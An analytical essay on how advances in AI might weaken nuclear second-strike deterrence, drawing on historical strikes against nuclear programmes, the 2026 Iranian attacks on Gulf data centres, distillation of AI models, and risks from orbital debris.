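*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the rival completely, D is the damage if the attempt fails, and I is the cost of launching the attack. Leaving I aside, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead needs a prize worth 19 times the damage it would suffer if it failed. At 99.9%, a prize worth about a third of that damage is enough. When the chance of destroying each warhead is already high, a small technical improvement can therefore make a reckless attack look worthwhile. The formula is crude because it treats one surviving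 warhead as just as bad as fifty.

In practice, warheads share submarines and missiles, so they tend to survive or be destroyed together. If the trailing state kept its 300 warheads on three submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, three warheads would survive on average. But the attacker's chance of destroying all 300 would be 97%, compared with 5% if each warhead's survival were independent. In the remaining 3% of cases, at least 100 warheads would survive. Spreading the warheads over many hiding places makes destroying them all much less likely.

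The attacker's mistakes can be correlated too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the trailing state has found a way to deceive the attacker's sensors and hide half its warheads. Then the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however good the attacker's missiles are, and if the deception works, about 150 warheads survive. Fearon points out that no state could test an attack of this kind in the real world. The attacker's 99% estimate would come from simulations, and a single wrong assumption could make that estimate wrong for every warhead at once.

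### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of shipping. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

To find submarines, AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, including sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects satellites to do much of the searching once AI has made them cheap. He writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that satellite radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Satellite lasers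 could detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would see it only occasionally.

Those drones are a weak point in the plan because most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve. The trailing state can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that a state worried about its submarines being found at sea could move them to a large inland lake, such as Superior or Baikal.

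The Cold War partly supports both sides of the argument. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes that the navy could track almost all of them. Winter-Levy accepts that there were such periods but thinks they never came close to allowing a disarming strike. The two accounts are compatible, because even one untracked submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The analyst Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

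Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, since the task mostly involves recognising a known type of vehicle in more satellite images than human analysts can review. But a truck can drive away after a satellite photographs it, so the attacker would have to follow every truck across a huge country and hit them all before they moved again. The defender has cheap ways to make this harder, such as netting over roads and decoy trucks.

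Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by striking without warning in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the only weapons in unknown places would be on a handful of submarines. Horowitz's doubts about hitting mobile launchers explicitly exclude this kind of surprise attack. A trailing state that feared one could keep more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, but this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

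Silos cannot move, so their survival depends on the accuracy of the attacker's missiles. In 1983 a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accuracy had since improved so much that an attacker could use low-yield warheads with little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the moral objections that have helped restrain leaders.

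Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that any computer could combine all the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike, because the problem may be computationally intractable. Winter-Levy is less sure. A problem can be intractable in general and still be solvable in the particular case an attacker faces, so Geist's argument is less reassuring than the practical obstacles.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

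American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, warning radars, bunkers and aircraft. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI does not change that. AI could help an attacker most through cyberattacks. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but that AI like Anthropic's Mythos, which has discovered software vulnerabilities, could help confuse or delay one.

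Goldstein and Salib note that nobody can hack the weapons themselves directly because they are not on a network, and that they can work with technology from the 1950s. Launch orders have to travel electronically, but Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An attacker also has to stay inside the network unnoticed for a long time. If the defender discovers the intrusion, it may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

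Even a successful attack on command and control might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter for the same purpose.

A cyberattack is useful to an attacker mainly because it could make many of the defender's weapons fail at once. Destroying 300 warheads takes hundreds of separate successes, but one flaw in a shared communications system could keep all 300 from launching for an hour, while the attacker keeps searching for launchers. This is why nuclear powers use several networks that run on different frequencies and software.

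### Shooting down what survives

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. These would be nearly useless against 300 warheads, but they could make a great difference after a successful first strike. If three warheads survived and arrived without decoys, the defence could fire 14 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop them all, assuming the interceptors failed independently. If they arrived with 41 convincing decoys, the defence would have only one interceptor for each object, and the chance of stopping all three warheads would fall to 17%.

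Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile earlier, while its engines are still burning. But they circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to reach the missile in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale envisions a constellation of about 100,000. If each extra missile launched from the same area at the same time required another 1,600, the full constellation could stop about 60. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, but not a full attack by China or Russia.

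Attacking with missiles has usually been cheaper than defending against them. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost to the United States of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Pimpale's central argument is that AI could make defence cheaper than attack by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, it would make sense for the defender to keep building them.

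The numbers do not fully support this. Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, but that would only bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the illustration needs a hundredfold fall. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spend between about half and 70% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that for nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become at least two-thirds cheaper. That is possible, because some components cost far more to design and test than to make, but it is a demanding assumption.

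Better missile defences would also push the trailing state towards other ways of delivering a weapon. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

### Who can adapt faster

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, distinguish how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage from how quickly threatened states respond. They expect deterrence to hold, mainly because the defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, while the attacker has to build something enormously complicated that works the first time. Fearon similarly expects factories, training and thousands of small disputes to delay even a brilliant design.

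Pimpale's scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with AI progressing at about its recent pace and not necessarily reaching superintelligence. Once its lead in AI was large enough, the attacker would take two to five years to build what it needed. Pimpale assumes that during this time the lead would let the attacker answer each of the trailing state's countermeasures faster than the trailing state could devise new ones.

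But the leader could hardly hide the purpose of 100,000 interceptors for that long. The trailing state would see them being deployed and could use the same years to add warheads, launchers and decoys. Pimpale's case is stronger for advances in software. Winter-Levy concedes that an AI that found mobile launchers in images the United States already collects could arrive without any visible sign, so other states would see no reason to change how they hide their launchers.

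Slow procurement could also hurt the defender. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a state which takes this long to change its forces may be unable to keep up if AI accelerates science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. In that scenario, submarines in 2040 would have to hide from sensors that might otherwise have taken a century to develop.

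The boldest prediction assumes superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that it would probably be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, with better sensors to find submarines and perhaps billions of mouse-sized drones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also expects AI to transform military technology, but it gives different answers for different rivals:

- **China** could probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI and could use it to strengthen its forces as the threat grew.
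- **Russia** has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Its weapons would buy time it could not use, and it might eventually collapse under economic pressure as the Soviet Union did.
- **Smaller nuclear powers** have fewer warheads and depend more on others for food and fuel, so a leader could disarm or pressure them more easily.

A study by Coates examines the technical conditions for a decisive strategic advantage, one of which is reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that powerful AI alone is unlikely to bring such an advantage, though the study was still forthcoming at the time, in February 2026.

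A lead of a few months, like America's over China today, seems far too short to remove China's deterrent if AI keeps advancing at its present pace. But nobody has shown that a disarming strike would be physically impossible, and most arguments that the deterrent would survive depend on the defender having time to respond. The defender might not have that time if AI research sped up so much that a few months brought decades of progress.

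### What a partial loss would do to the trailing state's terms

AI might weaken a deterrent without removing it. Suppose the leading state expected five warheads to hit it in retaliation instead of 300. Most academic specialists think this would change little, since no government would knowingly accept even a few nuclear strikes on its cities. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view called damage limitation. A president who expects the smaller loss may be more willing to escalate, and rivals who know this may be more willing to back down.

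In the AI example, if a nuclear war would leave both sides with −500, the leader would accept up to a 1.7% risk of war before conceding, and the trailing state up to 1.9%. If AI reduced the leader's loss so that war left it with −50, the leader would accept up to 7.8%. The trailing state would then have to back down first, although it could still kill millions of people in the leader's country. Even if backing down meant total defeat, it would accept a risk of only 6%.

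Nash's formula leads to the same conclusion. Each unit of harm that the leader no longer has to fear reduces the trailing state's share by half a unit, provided the leader believed the threat in the first place.

The trailing state would probably feel this first in moderately important disputes. Invading the trailing state would still be extremely dangerous, but the leader could press harder over Taiwan or access to chips, where it had held back because of a small risk of nuclear war.

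Pimpale observes that openly displaying superiority might make a rival give in without a war, but the rival would also learn what to prepare against. A secret capability, such as hidden access to a rival's network, brings no concessions, so the leader could benefit from it only by attacking.

### Why the fear of losing a deterrent is dangerous

A trailing state could act as if it were about to lose its deterrent even if it never does. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can actually do. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), an account of the OpenAI paper, distinguishes gradual from abrupt gains. If AI's benefits are gradual, the trailing state would lose more by fighting than by staying behind, but if it expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive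 advantage, it may prefer to attack first.

Patell and Guest put this in a simple model. The trailing state compares what it would lose by fighting now with what it would lose if the leader later destroyed it as an independent state. If it would lose a quarter as much by fighting now, it attacks once it thinks the chance of being destroyed later is above 25%. Its estimate of that chance could be badly wrong, because neither side can test a disarming strike.

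Less drastic responses are also dangerous. Dispersing launchers on fast-moving trucks makes them harder to hit but more likely to crash. Delegating the authority to fire, as Eisenhower did, would also make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect some frightened governments to go further and build systems that launch automatically unless somebody regularly stops them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that all nuclear powers would have to assume a greater risk of losing their weapons once disarming strikes became more feasible, so these measures could spread well beyond the two states in the race.

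Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike largely determines how much risk it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has more reason to let machines speed up the decision than one that can wait to make sure a warning is real. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues still think governments might delegate launch decisions to AI as it shortens the time they have to decide.

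In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was faulty and told his superiors so. An officer who had heard for years that AI was about to make a disarming strike possible might find it harder to make the same judgment.

Arms control could reduce some of this fear by limiting the number of weapons each side has and letting each check the other's. But the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. Washington has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

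## What sabotage and strikes on a rival's programme achieve

A trailing state that expects to fall further behind may try to slow the leader by force. No state has openly attacked a frontier AI project for this purpose, so the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and, since 2026, from Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf. An attacker has to weigh the time it hopes to gain against what it would lose by attacking and what the target does next.

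### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it started running. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had no casualties. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the strike delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that the raid on the Osiraq reactor did little to delay an Iraqi bomb, because the reactor was a poor way to make one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium. Iraq estimated that the reactor could make about 2 kilograms a year, while the CIA estimated 1 and Israel 8. To make enough in secret, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor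 about 1,200 times. French technicians were always on site, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they had noticed.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, but they did not see the new programme. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

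Some of this growth might have happened without the raid, since Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980. Defenders also point out that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed it onto a slower technical route. A decade later Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

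American intelligence suspected something similar early on. The Independent (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981 that called the setback temporary and said the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, described the setback as significant but Iraq's long-range ambitions as probably unchanged.

The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed finally stopped Iraq's nuclear programme. Neither would have happened without Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

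### The Syrian reactor, 2007

Israel's second raid on a reactor went better. In September 2007 it bombed one that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said the following year that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation.

Israel had first asked the United States to do the bombing. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or justification. But few leaders condemned Israel after it bombed the reactor, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and there is no public evidence that it ever built another reactor.

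Nobody can say how many years the 2007 raid on Syria's al Kibar reactor gained, because there was no later programme to measure. Syria had only one reactor, needed foreign help to build it, and was in a civil war from 2011. The Islamic State captured the area around al Kibar in 2014, so the raid may have kept it from capturing a reactor, a danger nobody had in mind in 2007.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted this.

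Around the start of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Stuxnet may not have caused all of these failures, because Iranian centrifuges often broke on their own. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the setback at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. In a 2013 article, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while Stuxnet was active, and that the discovery of Stuxnet made Iran more careful about protecting its plants.

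Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran had no reason to retaliate at first because it did not know it was under attack. But a secret attack cannot win concessions, and Stuxnet lost most of its value once Iran discovered it. Iran also developed its own capacity for cyberattacks. In 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

### The 2025 strikes on Iran

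In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme openly, and on June 22 the United States joined in. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025) reports that American forces hit three nuclear sites with more than a dozen 30,000-pound bombs and more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles. Within two weeks there were at least five official assessments of the result:

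| Who made the assessment | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Enrichment could resume in "a matter of months" |
| Pentagon | One to two years |
| US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" to rebuild the three sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" |

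The first of these became public through a leak, which Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press. President Trump rejected it and said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon gave no evidence for its own figure.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things (the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several of them). Grossi estimated how soon Iran could enrich some uranium again, and the Israeli commission estimated how soon it could build a weapon. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that the length of the delay depended on whether the underground facilities had survived and whether Iran could still get at its stockpile. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In July it suspended cooperation with the inspectors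 who could have checked what was left. As in Iraq after 1981, outsiders knew less about the programme after the attacks than before them.

Whatever delay the strikes achieved, the attackers did not consider the problem solved. They were bombing Iran again eight months later, by the end of February 2026.

### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they felt highly threatened by the prospect of the other state getting the bomb. The study links this sense of threat to a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly authoritarian government in the target, and opposed foreign policies. The prospect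 of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied these findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025.

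They also doubted that an attack would work. Iraq and Syria had each put their most important facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, and France stopped helping Iraq after Osirak. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others that nobody knew about, and had the engineers to rebuild. The United States has even more of these advantages in AI, with many large data centres, thousands of experts and several companies that each know how to train a frontier model.

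The finding about retaliation is a poor guide to what a trailing state would do, because the study covers only targets that had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey of the history includes a few targets that did have them. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, during a war it was already losing, and none landed near it. Even when the target was weaker, the United States decided not to bomb China's programme in the early 1960s or North Korea's in 1994, partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

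### The Gulf data centres, 2026

Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 are closer to what a trailing state might do, because a weaker country was attacking a stronger one's technology. On March 1, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to companies and governments. A nearby explosion damaged a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS initially reported damage to buildings and power supplies, and water damage from putting out fires (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

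AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that the region keeps running if one fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* explains that this design cannot cope with a coordinated attack on several zones. Three of the UAE's largest banks reported disruption, as did payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem.

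The damage lasted far longer than a normal outage:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Two of three UAE zones and one Bahrain zone go offline |
| April 2 | Iran says it has hit Amazon's Bahrain centre again |
| April 30 | 37 UAE services are still disrupted, and Amazon expects recovery to take several more months |
| July 21 | Iran fires missiles at the Bahrain centre |
| September 15 | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones |

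The April figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By September, the damage in Bahrain covered several availability zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

After Iranian strikes damaged AWS data centres, most customers restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Those who had kept everything in one damaged location lost it permanently. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so the attacks hardly affected its expansion.

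Iran gave several reasons for the attacks. In March, Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to reveal how data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In April, the Revolutionary Guards called their attack retaliation for the assassination of Iranians. They had warned of such attacks if the assassinations continued (Ynet, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). In July, they said they were retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin (w.media, 2026, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

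The military value of the strikes is unclear. The American armed forces use AWS, and news organisations reported that the forces had used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, during the campaign against Iran. But an Air Force contractor told reporters that classified work stays in data centres inside the United States. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were doing military work. RUSI thinks Iran may also have wanted to disrupt daily life, and to punish Gulf states for hosting American companies by ruining those states' reputation as safe places to invest.

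The strikes did impose such costs. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, one of them in Iran. CNN reported that month that insurance for data centres had become much more expensive and sometimes unobtainable (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, carried by Egypt Independent, 2026).

The attacks have achieved little as coercion. If the April strike was meant to deter further attacks on Iran, it had failed by July. There was a ceasefire in late April, but Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which hurt its enemies far more, so the attack on the data centres probably had little to do with the ceasefire.

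The AWS sites were commercial cloud facilities, and Iran did not interrupt any known project to train a frontier model. An attack on such a project would destroy expensive chips, and the developer might lose months of work while it replaced them. But it would keep what its researchers had learned, and if it had stored copies of the partly trained model elsewhere, it could continue training on other machines. Most frontier data centres are also in the United States, much further from any rival than Bahrain is from Iran, and bombing them would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

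### How the UAE is responding

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening a much bigger target, the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had planned a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of power, one of the largest AI data centre projects outside the United States. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the map was right.

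In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are also considering:

- putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains
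- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling

The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead on its original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and timing.

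Iraq and Iran also dispersed and hid their nuclear facilities after the attack on Osirak. If the UAE does the same, a second Iranian campaign would have to hit more, better-defended targets to do as much damage. Guarding and connecting several sites would cost the UAE more than running one. Training a large model across distant sites is also harder than training it in one place, so dispersal may slow an AI project even if nobody attacks it again.

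### When delay is worth having

Braut-Hegghammer asks in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" A state that trails in AI might use the time to catch up.

Suppose the leader is 93 days ahead, as in Raschka's comparison, and both sides are advancing at the same speed. Sabotage that stops the leader for 60 days cuts its lead to 33 days, as long as the trailing state keeps working at full speed. If the leader retaliates and stops the trailing state for 60 days too, the lead returns to 93 days and both sides have lost 60 days of work.

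The leader might also respond as Iraq did, by putting more money and people into the project. If that made it 25% faster than the trailing state, it would gain a quarter of a day every day and recover the lost 60 days in 240 days. After that, it would be further ahead than if the trailing state had left it alone. The American government might respond to such an attack by running AI development like a wartime programme, which would probably speed up the leader more than the damage to a data centre had slowed it.

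Braut-Hegghammer expects the result to depend on how advanced the target is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too difficult and give up. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and has more people and institutions with a reason to demand it. America's AI industry is clearly at the later stage, which suggests that an attack would delay it only briefly and make America more determined.

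A trailing state could use the delay from sabotage to negotiate. Stuxnet destroyed at most about 1,000 centrifuges, and by 2013 Iran had about 19,000. The 2015 nuclear agreement cut the number to about 6,000 and let inspectors check. If sabotage helped to keep Iran short of a bomb until it signed, that mattered far more than the destroyed centrifuges. But sanctions also pushed Iran towards the agreement, and nobody can separate the two effects. The gains did not last, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran expanded its programme again.

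Delaying a rival's AI programme can also give a trailing state time to protect itself. If China thought that AI would soon let the United States find its missile launchers, a delay of two years could be enough to build more of them and hide them better. This is perhaps the most promising use of delay, since China would not need to catch up in AI or get the United States to agree to anything. It works only if China can finish this work before the US programme recovers.

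An early attack is likely to gain more than a late one. Israel hit the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before either was running, and in Sytsma's model a follower's efforts are mostly wasted once an intelligence explosion has begun. But an early attacker has the weakest evidence that its rival is dangerous, so it risks starting a war over a project that might have achieved little.

### Copying instead of breaking

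A trailing state can also narrow the gap by stealing the leader's work. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal places spying below sabotage and open attack on its ladder of escalation.

The cheapest method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require spies, because anyone with access to the stronger model can collect its outputs. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

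Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

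Both sides have a motive for their answers, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. Who is right matters for leverage, because the leader can restrict access to its models much more easily than it can stop foreign engineers from having good ideas. If the official is right, the United States could widen the gap by guarding its models better. If distillation is only one factor, China would stay fairly close anyway. A real test would be whether the gap grew after American companies cut off suspected distillers.

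A trailing state can negotiate better terms by copying its rival's AI, which gives it a better fallback if talks fail, or by threatening sabotage, which makes failure worse for the rival. If the talks do fail, the state that copied still has better AI, while the state that made the threat has to carry it out or back down.

Copying also has limits. A company can distil only models it can use, so it cannot distil systems that American laboratories keep to themselves. Those systems could matter most if AI began to speed up AI research. Spies could get around this by stealing a trained model, but China would still be short of chips to run it.

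A state that relies on copying also has a reason to leave the leader's projects alone. If Chinese companies learn a great deal from each new American model, an attack that stopped American progress for six months would leave them with nothing new to copy during that time. They would gain more from the attack once they could make progress without American models.

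## Threats to orbits, cables and supplies that everyone depends on

A weapon that fills an orbit with debris can destroy the attacker's own satellites and those of countries that have no part in the dispute, whereas a missile that destroys a rival's data centre leaves the attacker's data centres running.

In Nash's formula, a threat improves a state's terms by half the difference between the rival's loss and its own. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units if low orbits became unusable. The threat is worth 45 to a state that would lose 10, but only 15 to one that would lose 70. Such a threat therefore suits states that depend on the resource much less than their rival does. The formula covers only two parties, so it leaves out what bystanders lose. But bystanders can punish the attacker, which adds to the attacker's loss.

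### How debris spreads

Low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground, contains more than 90% of all satellites. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) lists a total of 17,247 active satellites as of November 18, 2026, including 11,195 that belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service.

Satellites move so fast that even a small fragment can wreck one. The wreck produces more fragments, which can hit more satellites. In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler and a colleague warned that such collisions could eventually sustain themselves. Suppose each break-up causes, on average, half of another break-up before its fragments fall out of orbit. One break-up then leads to one more in total (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on), and the chain dies out. If each causes an average of 1.1 more, the chain keeps growing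 even if nobody attacks again. This average rises with the number of satellites and with how long fragments stay in orbit.

How long debris stays in orbit depends on altitude, because the thin upper atmosphere drags low fragments down within a few years, while higher ones can stay up for decades or centuries. McDowell counts 14,712 active satellites and only 33 catalogued pieces of debris in the lower part of low orbit, compared with 1,493 active satellites and 9,169 pieces in the upper part. These counts exclude fragments too small to track.

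In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites at an altitude of about 480 kilometres. The test made 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and endangered Russian cosmonauts on the International Space Station, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Most of those pieces have since burnt up, but much of the debris from a Chinese test in 2007, at about 860 kilometres, is still in orbit. Because debris lasts longer at higher altitudes, a state that wanted to ruin an orbit for a generation would have to create the debris high up, where there are fewer satellites to hit.

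No state has yet destroyed another's satellite in war. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* found that states fighting current wars use only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming their signals.

### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A nuclear weapon can disable satellites far beyond the reach of its blast. On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in an artificial radiation belt, which damaged satellites each time they passed through it. Seven satellites failed within months, when only about two dozen were working. The United States had accidentally damaged its own satellites and one belonging to an ally. The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime* notes that the test damaged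 Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite.

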